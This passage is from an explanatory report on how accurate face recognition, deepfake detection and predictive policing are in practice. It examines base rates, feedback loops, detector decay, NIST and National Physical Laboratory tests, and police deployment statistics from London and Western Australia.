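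On real portraits taken in controlled conditions, both thresholds were much stricter than intended. The lower one produced a false match rate of about 0.0007%. This did little harm at first, since even the higher threshold rejected only 0.3% of genuine pairs. But when Apila aimed for a false match rate of 0.001%, the threshold from one dataset rejected 0.2% of genuine pairs and the one from the other rejected 5.9%.

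### Why most alerts can be false

As with the invented street camera, precision can collapse when the people sought are rare. If π is the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist, then

precision = (TPIR × π) / (TPIR × π + FPIR × (1 − π))

Suppose 10,000 people walk past a camera, and the system has a true positive identification rate (TPIR) of 89% and a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.017%. British testers measured these rates for live face recognition. The table shows the expected number of alerts.

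| Passers-by on the watchlist | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.7 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 34% |
| 10 | 8.9 | 1.7 | 84% |

A force that reported 84% precision at one site and 34% at another might just have chosen a second site where fewer wanted people go.

When only one passer-by is on the list, a small percentage-point rise in the FPIR can reduce precision more than a much larger fall in the TPIR. If poor light reduced the TPIR from 89% to 60%, precision would fall from 34% to 26%. If it instead raised the FPIR from 0.017% to 0.05%, precision would fall to 15%.

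Test sets with an unrealistically high base rate inflate precision. Miyachi and Uys report that their deepfake detector achieved an average precision (a measure that combines precision across thresholds) of 98.9% on a large collection of face images. They acknowledge that this figure was inflated because most of the images were fake.

### When police records show where police looked

Using operational data would remove many of these mismatches, but police records have a bias of their own. Lin and colleagues point out in their work on self-driving cars that operational records depend on choices about which events to log and how to define them. Police record a drug deal only if an officer sees it or somebody reports it, so a street with no recorded deals may have no dealing or may just have no patrols. Statisticians call this a selective labels problem, because the correct answer is available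 only for cases that an earlier decision selected.

Predictions based on such records can make the bias worse. In a hypothetical example, two districts have the same amount of drug dealing, but past patrols have recorded 60 offences in the first and 40 in the second. Each day a program sends the only patrol to the district with more recorded offences, and the patrol finds one more. After 100 days the first district has 160 recorded offences and the second still has 40, although the amount of drug dealing is still the same in both.

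PredPol, a commercial program that predicted where crime would occur, used a model developed for earthquake aftershocks. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) cites an explanation that the model suits earthquakes better because "you have seismographs everywhere". Police are not everywhere, and *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that PredPol therefore predicts policing more than crime, since extra patrols lead to extra arrests, which the program uses as grounds for still more patrols in the same area.

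Semsar and colleagues simulated this process for 300 days using crime records from Baltimore. They compared a version of PredPol with two simpler maps of crime hot spots, one based on the past month's records and the other on a longer history. Each day the programs distributed 40 or 400 imaginary officers among the city's neighbourhoods. One officer had a 50% chance of detecting a crime in the same neighbourhood, and two officers had a 75% chance. The simulation added detected crimes to the records used for the next day's prediction. In half of the eight settings, it also added a random 40% of all crimes, to represent reports from the public. The researchers ran each setting 20 times.

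PredPol detected the largest share of crimes on average in seven of the eight settings. But the distribution of officers among neighbourhoods became more unequal in all eight settings with PredPol, in six with the one-month map and in three with the long-term map. By the last day, the long-term map was the most accurate in six settings.

The racial effects depended on the data. PredPol focused more on Black neighbourhoods when the programs used only aggravated assaults, but more on White neighbourhoods in most settings when they used all crimes. Lum and Isaac's earlier simulation of drug crime in Oakland had sent police mainly to poor and minority areas. The direction of the bias in one city is therefore a poor guide to its direction in another.

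In the Baltimore simulation, the city's existing crime records were treated as complete, every neighbourhood had the same reporting rate and patrols didn't deter crime. The simulation therefore shows how the feedback works but can't measure its size in a real city. Semsar and colleagues cite a randomised field trial that found no significant racial difference in arrests between days when an algorithm chose the patrol areas and days when analysts did. However, the trial didn't examine long-term feedback, and the analysts may have had biases of their own.

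Reports from victims don't entirely solve the problem. In a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues, districts where victims reported fewer crimes got fewer predicted hot spots, whatever their actual crime rate.

### Deepfakes and opponents who adapt

Criminals change their methods, sometimes to avoid detection. Deepfake detectors are a useful example because new programs for making fakes come out constantly, and researchers have tested detectors on fakes from both old and new programs. Many of these tests use AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

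*Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection* (Richings, Leblanc and colleagues, 2025) used two versions of DeepSpeak, a dataset of webcam videos of people talking and fakes based on them. A detector trained on the older version caught 98.7% of the fakes in that version, but only 64.2% of those in a version generated in April 2025 with other programs. AUC fell much less, from 0.997 to 0.902, which suggests that an unsuitable threshold caused part of the loss. About half of the newer fakes were talking avatars made from a single still image, a type absent from the older version, so the test measured a change in the kind of fake as well as an improvement in quality.

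The losses can be larger on media in circulation. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from social media and from users of a free detection service. They tested nine freely available detectors and reported that average AUC was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on the detectors' original test data. These are relative reductions, and the paper's figures for the three video detectors give about 41% rather than 50%. Even so, the average AUC for each type of media was 0.51 to 0.55, barely better than guessing. They suggest that some detectors had learned correlations that existed only in academic datasets.

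The best commercial detectors did much better, with accuracies of 78% for video, 89% for audio and 82% for images. The audio figure may be too high, because the researchers used commercial detectors to help label some of the recordings. The whole collection was harder to classify than a random sample would be, because people often submitted items they couldn't judge themselves.

Some of the gap between free and commercial detectors came from poor tuning. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) adjusted the settings of one of the simple open methods and reached 81% accuracy on the images, 18 points above that method's earlier result. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin and colleagues tested detectors on political media shared between 2018 and September 2025. No academic or government detector scored an AUC above 0.75 for images or 0.74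 for video, and paid detectors generally did better there too.

Newer systems have improved but still miss many fakes. Miyachi and Uys, who work for the detection company BitMind, tested its April 2026 detector on the Deepfake-Eval-2024 videos and got an AUC of 0.82. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of genuine videos, it caught only 24% of the fakes. Police who had to check thousands of mostly genuine videos would need a threshold at least that strict.

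Regular updates seem to help. On a fixed set of videos from recent generators, AUC rose from 0.864 for BitMind's oldest version to 0.936 for its newest. The newer versions had trained on fakes from the same families of generators, but their design may also have changed, so fresh data may not explain the whole gain. A detector can also keep working for some time after updates stop. The April version still caught 92% of new fake images and 80% of new fake videos in late June and early July 2026, with no clear decline over those weeks.

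An old deepfake detector may still work well on a new generator whose fakes resemble those the detector was trained on. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) examined 21 generators from 2016 to 2024. After accounting for how well a detector recognised a generator's fakes, it found that the generator's release date had no significant effect on the reliability of the detector's confidence scores. With only 21 generators, the study could have missed a modest effect.

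Researchers may also have prepared for the wrong fakes. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) traces the standard benchmarks to the celebrity face-swap videos that appeared in 2017. It argues that they under-represent fakes that classmates, colleagues or acquaintances make of one another, and fakes shared in private messages. A local police force may well encounter these more often than a forged speech by a president.

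People who make fakes can also exploit a detector's weaknesses. Many detectors rely on faint traces left by the generating program, and *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) warns that compression, re-encoding or screen capture can erase them. Miyachi and Uys report that shrinking face-swap images to 128 pixels reduced the AUC of BitMind's detector from 0.94 to 0.80 and that of an older detector from 0.86 to 0.36, which means the older one usually rated fakes as less suspicious than genuine images. Chandra and colleagues found that detectors missed a 26% larger share of audio fakes when background music was added, even after further training on similar recordings. Forgers already add music routinely, and doing so takes no knowledge of how a detector works.

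## How much accuracy does face recognition lose outside the laboratory?

The leading face recognition algorithms make very few errors on good photographs, even when they search millions of people, but they make more errors on street video. In the closest thing to a direct comparison, one algorithm identified British volunteers in every still photograph but missed about 11% of their walks past police cameras on sunny days.

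### Mugshots, visas and border photographs

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known test, the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE). Developers submit algorithms, and NIST runs them on images it keeps secret. In its verification tests, an algorithm decides whether two images show the same person, as at a passport gate. In its identification tests, the algorithm searches a database for one face, as a detective might with a suspect's photograph.

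NIST's images come from visas, visa applications, border crossings, arrests, kiosks and less controlled settings, according to *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology* (Knott, Serna and colleagues, 2025). Trained officials and identity documents establish who is in each image. Biometric Update's *Newer algorithms join incumbent facial recognition developers among accuracy leaders* lists some of the identification tests, including searches of 1.6 million and 12 million mugshots, searches with webcam images, and searches with mugshots taken at least 12 years later.

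The French company IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its algorithm ranked first in every mugshot category, including the search of 12 million people. It also ranked first at matching border images to visa photographs, with over 40% fewer errors than the company's 2025 version. The announcement gave no error rates, but in 2024 an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of the people it should have found, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024).

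A buyer can't assume that every product performs as well as the best ones. More than 350 algorithms have entered the verification tests. In March 2026, Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported that a new entry from Iris ID placed just above the middle. Its best ranking was 112th, on pairs of border photographs. At a threshold that allowed one false match in a million, it rejected 1.08% of genuine pairs.

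Old software is another risk. In the presentation *Face Recognition*, NIST scientist Grother (2026) compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, while algorithms from 2024 and 2025 matched them strongly.

Grother uses the term "capture envelope" for the conditions in which face recognition works, which include limits on blur, resolution, lighting and head angle. He argues that within these limits a leading algorithm will always find a person who is in the database, if the stored photograph is not too old and nobody has manipulated the image. He adds exceptions, including twins and covered faces. The remaining errors come mainly from very poor images, long gaps between photographs, children and injuries.

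Face recognition now works on a wider range of photographs than it once did. Grother added his own 2004 portrait to a database of 12 million other people and searched it with other photographs of himself. Algorithms matched the portrait to a 2014 picture in which his head was turned 90 degrees. They still failed on a few images. For one of these, only a single Chinese algorithm found him, and it ranked him 15th. One man's photographs can't provide an error rate for the public, but they show that the best software can now recognize someone whose head is turned.

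### Are the test images too good?

In *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores*, Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025) argue that accuracy figures as high as 99.95% are misleading about real use. They say most benchmark images are clear and static, whereas people on a street wear sunglasses and masks, look away from the camera, and walk through rain and crowds. They acknowledge that 14% of benchmark images now come from service-desk webcams, but consider these still too simple.

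Many of NIST's images are operational data. Police took the mugshots during real arrests, and border officers photographed real travellers. The collection also had faults typical of operational data, and NIST (2021) removed profile views, tattoos that contained faces, faces on T-shirts, and photographs hanging on the wall behind the person. Every algorithm's miss rate fell as a result, so the earlier rates had been slightly too high.

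This reply works well for a police force that wants to search old mugshots with new ones. It doesn't work for street cameras, because people walking past them haven't been asked to stand still and face the lens, as they can be for a mugshot. An earlier NIST identification report, from 2018, explicitly excluded people in video, which NIST tested separately. Grother's list of current tests includes one from 2024 on video of people who are not cooperating with the camera. Canmetin and colleagues are right that a mugshot score can't justify a street deployment, but the fault lies more with those who use the score that way than with the test.

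Keeping the test images secret stops developers from training on them, but Knott and colleagues point out that it also stops independent experts from checking the images for hidden problems. They add that some vendors never submit their software and that NIST doesn't test cloud services. They instead collect recent web images of named people and use the scores from the systems being tested to work out which faces show the same person. They tested five cloud services this way and found lower accuracy for Asian women.

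Canmetin and colleagues also object that test data may not represent the people a system will scan. Grother found that this can matter a lot even with photographs from official applications. He set one algorithm's threshold for an overall rate of about one false match in 33,000 comparisons, then looked at men aged 20 to 35. The rate was about one in 24,000 for pairs of men born in Poland and one in 1,550 for pairs born in Ghana. A threshold chosen using Polish faces would therefore produce about 15 times as many false matches as expected when applied to Ghanaian faces.

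### Predicting accuracy in a larger database

Canmetin and colleagues' last objection is that even 12 million faces are too few, because some companies search hundreds of millions of images from the web. This objection matters much less for live face recognition, where watchlists usually contain thousands of images. For web-scale searches, however, nobody has a large enough test database, so accuracy has to be forecast.

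*A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) presents a method for forecasting "correctness", or κ, the share of people a system identifies correctly when everyone it searches for is in the database.

Their model starts with a system that can sort people into groups but can't distinguish members of the same group. If four people in the database share a group, the system has a one-in-four chance of picking the right one. Across the four of them, it gets one right on average. The same is true for a group of any size, so κ equals the number of occupied groups divided by the number of people, n. If a fraction π_i of the population belongs to group i, the expected value is

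κ(n) = (1/n) × Σ [1 − (1 − π_i)ⁿ]

The expression in square brackets is the probability that at least one of the n people belongs to group i. As the database grows, more of the new people fall into groups that already have a member, and κ declines.

Rocher and colleagues found that the same curve often fits the results of face recognition software, even though the software doesn't sort people into fixed groups. They describe the curve with two numbers. Entropy measures how finely the system divides the population on average, and tail complexity measures how much of the population belongs to a long tail of rare groups. They estimate both from accuracy in small databases, then extend the curve to larger ones. For example, if a system identifies 99% of people in a database of 100 and 80% in a database of 1,000, they forecast 21% in a database of 10,000. Assuming another 19-point drop would give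 61%.

Rocher and colleagues forecast a much more gradual decline in accuracy for Google's FaceNet, an older face recognition algorithm that other researchers had tested on up to a million faces. They estimated that it would correctly identify 62% of people among all 7.53 billion alive. A method that identifies authors by their writing style was about as accurate as FaceNet among 100 people, but its accuracy fell quickly once there were more than about 1,000.

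The 62% figure is very uncertain. For machine-learning methods, including face recognition, the typical forecasting error was 10 percentage points when the small tests covered 10% of the target population. It rose to 23 points when they covered 0.1%, and the FaceNet tests covered only about 0.013% of the world's population. The method still did better than the simpler curves researchers had used before. At 10% coverage, an exponential curve had an error of 17.5 points and a polynomial curve had an error of 26 points.

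The forecasts also assume that the person is in the database, so they can't predict how often a street camera will wrongly flag a passer-by who is not on the watchlist.

### Damaging images on purpose

Real photographs usually have several faults at once, which makes it hard to tell which one caused an error. In the experiment with computer-generated faces mentioned above, Cuellar and colleagues controlled each fault separately. They generated 50,000 faces with StyleGAN3, a program trained on photographs from Flickr, and labelled their race and gender with another program, FairFace. After they removed children's faces and images that their editing software couldn't process, 44,438 faces remained.

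For each run, they drew a database of 167 faces, chosen to resemble the US population, and 167 faces to search for. Of these, 83 were in the database and 84 were not. They repeated this 256 times and damaged the search images in five ways:

- **Contrast:** they multiplied the pixel values by between 0.25 and 4.
- **Brightness:** they added up to 100 to pixel values that can range from 0 to 255.
- **Motion blur:** they smeared the image horizontally, at strengths of up to 100.
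- **Pose:** they turned the head in steps.
- **Resolution:** they shrank the image to as little as 1% of its original scale, then enlarged it again.

The search used ArcFace, a freely available algorithm, with the threshold its developers recommend. The system returned every face that passed the threshold, as it might for an officer who reviews all candidates above a certain score.

Blur and low resolution increased misses more than changes in brightness and contrast did. False positives mostly peaked near the original image quality. Cuellar and colleagues suggest that degrading an image lowers the similarity scores of wrong matches as well as right ones, so fewer wrong matches pass a fixed threshold. The highest false positive rate was about a twentieth of the highest miss rate.

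False positives tended to be most common for Black people, especially Black women, and were often rarest for White men, but these differences shrank as the images got worse. Misses were more common for Asian and Black women, and those differences grew. With blurrier images, an investigator might therefore worry less about unequal false accusations and more about unequal failures to find the right person.

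Cuellar and colleagues write in their discussion that false positives and misses both increase with image damage, but in their results false positives mostly fell. The results are the better guide to the experiment, though they may not hold for other software. Grother warns that extremely small images, such as 32 by 24 pixels, can produce high similarity scores between different people, and that turning the head raises both false positives and misses. He recommends keeping such images out of the system.

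The design has other limits:

- When a person was in the database, the search image was an altered copy of the image stored there. Police normally compare different photographs, often taken years apart, so the experiment probably underestimates misses on good images.
- The researchers forced the system to compare images even when it couldn't detect a face. Many operational systems would reject these images, so the error rates for badly damaged faces may be too high.
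- Only about 5% of the generated faces had the label "Black", and all the labels came from software.
- A database of 167 faces is tiny by police standards, and a larger one would give more opportunities for false positives.
- The researchers tested one kind of damage at a time, whereas a frame from a security camera can be dark, blurred and small.

The error rates that Cuellar and colleagues list for face recognition, 0.0001% for false positives and 0.06% for misses, come from high-quality images. They therefore don't support the paper's conclusion that even in the worst conditions, face recognition is much more accurate than many traditional forensic methods. The experiment is more useful for showing which image faults matter than for predicting how often police will make mistakes.

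### Volunteers in a real crowd

The National Physical Laboratory's street dataset is much closer to police use. In July and August 2022, its staff recorded volunteers during five real deployments of live face recognition in London and Cardiff. The current version includes 401 people, all either extras from acting agencies or police cadets under 18. Each volunteer was supposed to walk past the cameras ten times. Staff scanned a badge for each walk to establish the ground truth, and recorded almost 4,000 passes this way.

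An estimated 132,000 members of the public also walked past. They gave the software a realistic workload, but the testers ignored matches to them because nobody could confirm who they were. The volunteers were not on the live watchlists. Staff later replayed the video against a test watchlist that combined the volunteers' photographs with about 180,000 real custody images.

Several conditions made recognition easier than it often is in practice. Staff told the volunteers to walk normally and not to bunch together. The volunteers didn't have to look at the camera, but they weren't supposed to look down at their phones. All five days were bright and sunny, though some people wore hats and sunglasses. Staff took the watchlist photographs to the police standard for custody images, within a day or two of the walks. However, the saved video had visible compression marks, which may have reduced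 accuracy.

*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) tested NEC's NeoFace, which London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police were using at the time. The software first searched for volunteers using about 4,000 still images of them, including selfies and phone pictures taken outdoors. It ranked the right person first every time and distinguished a pair of identical twins. This test was easy because the photographers usually retook pictures that were blurred or showed the person's eyes shut.

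On the street video, the same software had a true positive identification rate (TPIR) of 89%. Most of the loss came from the video itself, in which faces were moving, partly hidden or at an angle. The video searches also used a threshold, which the still-image searches did not, but this can explain only a small part of the loss. Mansfield calculated that, with an even stricter threshold, the software would have missed only five of the 1,143 phone pictures, a TPIR of more than 99%.

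The 89% figure also depended on tuning. The software ignores faces that are too small, unclear or turned away, and with stricter settings for London its TPIR was 85%. Testers relaxed those settings after seeing results from the same footage, which also raised false alerts from 10 to 12. A police force can adjust its settings too, but it won't have a list of correct answers to guide it.

In its March 2026 evaluation, the National Physical Laboratory ran Corsight's Apollo 4 on the same videos and also got a TPIR of 89%. The daily results for the two systems differed:

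| Deployment in 2022 | Estimated crowd | NEC TPIR | Corsight TPIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Street, 7 July | 24,000 | 90% | 84% |
| Oxford Street, 14 July | 35,000 | 91% | 91% |
| Oxford Street, 16 July | 38,000 | 83% | 85% |
| Piccadilly Circus, 28 July | 28,000 | 89% | 93% |
| Cardiff, 13 August | 7,000 | 94% | 91% |

Both systems performed poorly on 16 July, the busiest day. NEC's TPIR was 91% when no more than 70 people a minute were walking towards the camera, and 85% when there were more. On 16 July it was 91% for volunteers taller than 170 centimetres but 77% for shorter ones, probably because other people blocked the camera's view of them. Most of the police cadets came that day, so Mansfield couldn't fully separate the effect of their age from the effects of height and crowding.

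But crowding doesn't fully explain the results. On 7 July, Corsight had its worst result while NEC did well on the same footage, so a police force can't assume that a site where one product works will suit another.

Equipment problems can matter as much as the algorithm. In Cardiff, where the temperature reached 33°C, the cameras failed, and staff replaced them with a single camera but did not make the usual adjustments. Faces in the new footage were smaller and less frontal, and NEC's recognition rate fell significantly. It recovered after testers changed the software's settings and reran the videos. In live use, the system would have missed people on the watchlist who passed before anyone noticed the problem.

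False alerts were rare, with seven in almost 4,000 passes against the full watchlist at the threshold that gave Corsight's 89%. Scaled to a watchlist of 18,000 images, that rate is about one false alert in 5,700 passes. NEC's estimate was one in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000. These figures are approximate because they depend on so few events. Even if Corsight's seven alerts were independent, the true scaled rate could plausibly be between one in 2,800 and one in 14,000. The uncertainty is greater than that because the alerts involved only three volunteers.

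Police can lower the threshold for a match to miss fewer people, but this produces more false alerts. Lowering Corsight's threshold from 55 to 45 raised its TPIR to 94%, but also raised the expected false alert rate for 18,000 images to one in 830. At a threshold of 63, it produced no false alerts, but its TPIR fell to 83%.

At lower thresholds, false alert rates also differed between groups. At a threshold of 50, the expected rate for Black women was about one false alert in 375 passes with a watchlist of 18,000 images, while no White volunteer had a false alert even with the full watchlist. The College of Policing, which sets professional standards in England and Wales, suggests a rate below one in 1,000 in most situations. The National Physical Laboratory therefore judged the system inequitable at that threshold.

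It judged the system equitable at 55 because the differences there were not statistically significant. But three people with false alerts are too few to rule out a substantial difference. NEC's misses presented a similar problem. Its TPIR was 83% for Black women and 90% for the other groups combined, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

Despite these limits, the dataset provides a miss rate, which police alert records can't provide. Mansfield reports that earlier versions of NEC's software had a TPIR of about 72% and a false alert rate of one in 1,000, with watchlists of 2,000 to 4,000 images. Street performance has therefore improved a great deal, at least in summer daylight. The dataset can't show how either system performs at night, in the rain or with a ten-year-old custody photograph.

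### Distant cameras

In the London videos, NEC's software ignored faces with fewer than 60 pixels between the eyes. Distant or drone-mounted cameras often can't capture that much detail. According to *GaitFace* (2026), models trained on high-resolution faces are much less accurate on low-resolution surveillance images.

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, funds work on this problem through its BRIAR programme (Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range). *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) describes the programme's aim as recognising people from more than 300 metres away, through air turbulence, or from watchtowers and drones. Researchers combine the face with body shape and gait, the way a person walks, because gait remains visible when facial detail is lost. The BRIAR dataset covers about 1,760 people at distances of up to 1,000 metres,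 according to *GaitFace*. Access is highly restricted, so most independent researchers can't use it to check claims about long-range systems.

People are difficult to recognise from the air. In the *VReID-XFD* competition (2026), teams had to recognise whole people, rather than faces, in drone video. They were scored by mean average precision, which is 100% if a system ranks all the correct videos above all the wrong ones. When teams used drone footage to search footage from the ground, the average score fell from 33% at low altitude to 18% at very high altitude. When they searched other drone footage, it fell from 23% to 7%. Performance dropped sharply above 80 metres, where systems had to rely mainly on rough body shape and the colour of clothes. These scores are not comparable with the TPIR of a street camera, but they are far too low for police to identify someone without other evidence.

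### A benchmark from Brazil

Most public tests of bias in face recognition use racial categories from the United States or Europe. These omit *parda*, a category based on appearance and self-description that covers 45% of Brazilians. In *UFPR-PEs*, Diano, Biesseck and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from videos of 5,103 Brazilian politicians, who had declared their own race or colour in election records. The researchers searched its 547,519 video frames against 70,861 official portraits.

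The videos are compressed and mostly have a resolution of 360p to 720p. Diano and colleagues tested one algorithm, a version of ArcFace, which still ranked the right person first for 95.4% of frames. Its accuracy was 99.97% on easy frames, 98.97% on medium ones and 19.1% on hard ones.

Accuracy fell sharply on hard frames partly because of how Diano and colleagues defined them. They classified a frame as hard if its similarity to the politician's portrait was 0.30 or lower, which selected the frames that this type of algorithm was likely to get wrong. These frames made up only 5% of the total. The overall figure is more informative, but it may be optimistic for policing because politicians in public videos usually want people to see their faces.

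Accuracy was close to perfect for every group on easy and medium frames. On hard frames it was highest for White politicians, followed by Black and *parda* politicians, and lowest for those in the "yellow" and Indigenous categories. But when the researchers also included searches for people who were not in the database, Indigenous politicians had the highest accuracy. The order of the groups therefore depended on the task, and might also change with a different algorithm.

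## What do street deployments of live face recognition show?

Police records from Britain and Australia show very few false alerts from live face recognition, far fewer than staged tests in London and Cardiff suggested. But the records don't include the people on the watchlist whom the cameras missed, so they can't show how accurate the systems are overall.

### Early trials in Berlin and London

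In 2017 and 2018, Germany's federal police tested live face recognition at Südkreuz station in Berlin. Volunteers on the watchlist carried transponders that recorded when they passed the cameras, so the police could count misses as well as matches. The interior ministry reported an average hit rate above 80% and a false alarm rate below 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, a station with 100,000 passengers a day would still have 100 false alarms a day.

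London's Metropolitan Police used real watchlists in its early trials. Peter Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex reviewed six of the trials for the force and could verify only eight of 42 matches as correct. Police Professional's *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* contrasts this with the force's error rate of 0.1%, which it calculated by dividing its errors by all the faces scanned. The headline slightly overstates the finding, because an unverified match is not necessarily wrong. Fussey and Murray also found that watchlists were often out of date, so officers stopped people whose cases had already ended, which means that even a correct match could lead to an unjustified stop.

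### Nine errors in Western Australia

The same disagreement about error rates came up in Western Australia, where police ran a trial from 22 June to 31 October 2026. They put cameras on or near marked police vehicles for 100 deployments at 43 locations. According to the Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, the cameras scanned 1,380,882 faces and generated 292 alerts, nine of which were wrong. The force reported 122 arrests, contact with 146 registered sex offenders, and ten people identified for welfare checks.

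The force divided the nine errors by the number of scans and gave its error rate as 0.00065%. EconoTimes' *Western Australia Facial Recognition Trial Reports 122 Arrests, Alert Links Unspecified* (2026) divided them by the number of alerts and got about 3.1%. Both calculations are correct, but only the second shows how often an alert was wrong.

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is a scan to produce a wrong alert? | 9 ÷ 1,380,882 | 0.00065%, or one in 153,000 |
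| How likely is an alert to be wrong? | 9 ÷ 292 | 3.1%, or one in 32 |
| How likely is the system to miss someone on the list who walks past? | Misses ÷ all passes by people on the list | Unknown |

The error rate per scan measures how likely the cameras are to flag a passer-by wrongly. It is almost no use for judging whether officers can trust an alert, because nearly all scans produce no alert. Even if all 292 alerts had been wrong, the force could have reported an error rate of 0.02% per scan.

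The share of alerts that are wrong is more useful to an officer deciding whether to stop someone, but it changes with the crowd, as the base-rate formula predicts. At the Perth Royal Show, the cameras scanned 223,749 faces and generated 15 alerts, or about one per 15,000 scans, compared with one per 4,200 in the rest of the trial. At the trial's overall rate of wrong alerts per scan, the show would have produced one or two wrong alerts, or about 10% of its 15.

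Bill Rowlings, chief executive of the campaign group Civil Liberties Australia, accused the police of "severely gilding the lily" with the 0.00065% figure. Rowlings argued that the real error rate would depend on how many of the 122 people arrested were convicted. If half were not, it would be 50%. The objection appears in Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

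Rowlings is right that the police chose the most flattering figure, but convictions are a poor alternative measure. A court can acquit someone the cameras identified correctly. A conviction also doesn't show that face recognition led to the arrest. As EconoTimes points out, the force's summary doesn't include the number of arrests that followed directly from alerts.

The state's police commissioner, Col Blanch, said the nine false alerts had led to no arrests or complaints, although officers had questioned each person. Blanch called the number very low but added, "It's not zero." Rowlings also objected that the police had scanned almost 1.4 million faces without reasonable suspicion, an objection that would apply even if the system made no errors.

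The Western Australia Police Force now plans an internal evaluation. Before the trial, its *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025) said that independent audits would provide additional scrutiny.

### London's streets and railways

London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025, made 962 arrests and recorded ten false alerts, according to the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). Officers didn't stop four of the ten people wrongly flagged, and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each.

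The Metropolitan Police also publishes a log of individual deployments, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), which lists 295 between 6 January and 16 October. Across these deployments, police scanned about 4.65 million faces, received 2,878 alerts, of which 17 were confirmed false, and made 1,495 arrests. Confirmed false alerts were therefore about 0.0004% of scans and 0.6% of alerts.

The log counts about 50 alerts as true although officers never confirmed them, and a few rows don't add up. For Bromley on 29 September, for example, it lists seven alerts and four arrests, but no true or false alerts. Even if every unconfirmed or unclassified alert was wrong, about 97% of alerts were correct, which is far higher than in the early trials.

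By contrast, a 2026 trial on London's railways produced one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. Rail police spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces, Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*.

| Deployments | Faces scanned | False alerts | Scans per false alert | Arrests | Scans per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London streets, September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 10 | About 300,000 | 962 | About 3,100 |
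| London streets, January to October 2026 | 4.65 million | 17 | 273,000 | 1,495 | 3,100 |
| Western Australia, June to October 2026 | 1.38 million | 9 | 153,000 | 122 | 11,300 |
| London railways, 2026 | Over 500,000 | 1 | About 500,000 | 0 | No arrests |

At the rate of arrests on London's streets, 500,000 scans would have led to about 160 arrests. There may have been none on the railways because the watchlist was much shorter, or because few people on it travelled through the stations. The cameras may also have missed some of them. A count of alerts isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, so the lack of arrests doesn't prove that the software was inaccurate.

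### Did the staged tests predict these results?

From a staged test of NEC's software, the National Physical Laboratory estimated one false alert in 6,000 passes with a watchlist of 10,000 images. In 2026, the Metropolitan Police's watchlists mostly contained between 17,000 and 19,000 images. Scaled to a list of 18,000, the estimate is about one in 3,300. At that rate, 4.65 million faces would produce about 1,400 false alerts, but the police recorded 17.

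The threshold probably explains much of this difference. The staged estimate was for a threshold of 0.6, but the Metropolitan Police used 0.64 in every deployment it logged in 2026. A stricter threshold also increases misses, so the force may miss more than the 11% of passes that NEC's software missed in the staged test.

Differences in counting may also matter. Unlike laboratory testers, the police rely on officers to discover errors, and their count of faces is only an estimate. At Wood Green in north London, the log lists 31,385 faces and 19 alerts on 22 May, but 4,324 faces and 15 alerts on 16 September, when the deployment was only about an hour and a half shorter. The street may have been quieter or the cameras may have covered less of it, but the software may also have counted faces differently. If it did, the rates per scan for the two days aren't comparable.

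The staged estimate was also imprecise because it came from so few false alerts, though it erred in the reassuring direction. The low rate in Western Australia is further evidence that good results can carry over to new places, since the police there planned to use the same NEC algorithm as the Metropolitan Police.

A report of no false alerts means little when a deployment is small. In November 2025, British immigration officials tried live face recognition at the port of Holyhead in Wales. Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition* reports that the system scanned about 7,500 faces in eight deployments, with watchlists of up to 4,868 people, and generated no false alerts. This suggests that the system met its target of at most one false alert per 1,000 faces, since that rate would have produced seven or eight. But at the rate from the staged test, adjusted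 for the shorter watchlist, the system would still have had a better than even chance of producing none.

### Counting the people the cameras miss

When someone on the watchlist walks past without triggering an alert, the police have no record of it. The system immediately deletes that person's face data, as it does for everyone else who doesn't match. This protects the public's privacy but prevents the police from checking for misses later. The Metropolitan Police's log and Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) both list alerts, arrests and faces seen, but not misses.

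The number of misses could be large without affecting anything in these logs. If the true positive identification rate (TPIR) is known, the expected number is

misses = correct alerts × (1 − TPIR) / TPIR

The Metropolitan Police had about 2,860 alerts in 2026 that officers didn't find to be false. Its log doesn't record how often the cameras missed people on the watchlist, so that number has to be estimated from an assumed TPIR. If the TPIR was 89%, as in the staged test, the cameras missed people on the watchlist about 350 times. If it was 70%, they missed them about 1,200 times, and if it was 50%, about 2,900 times.

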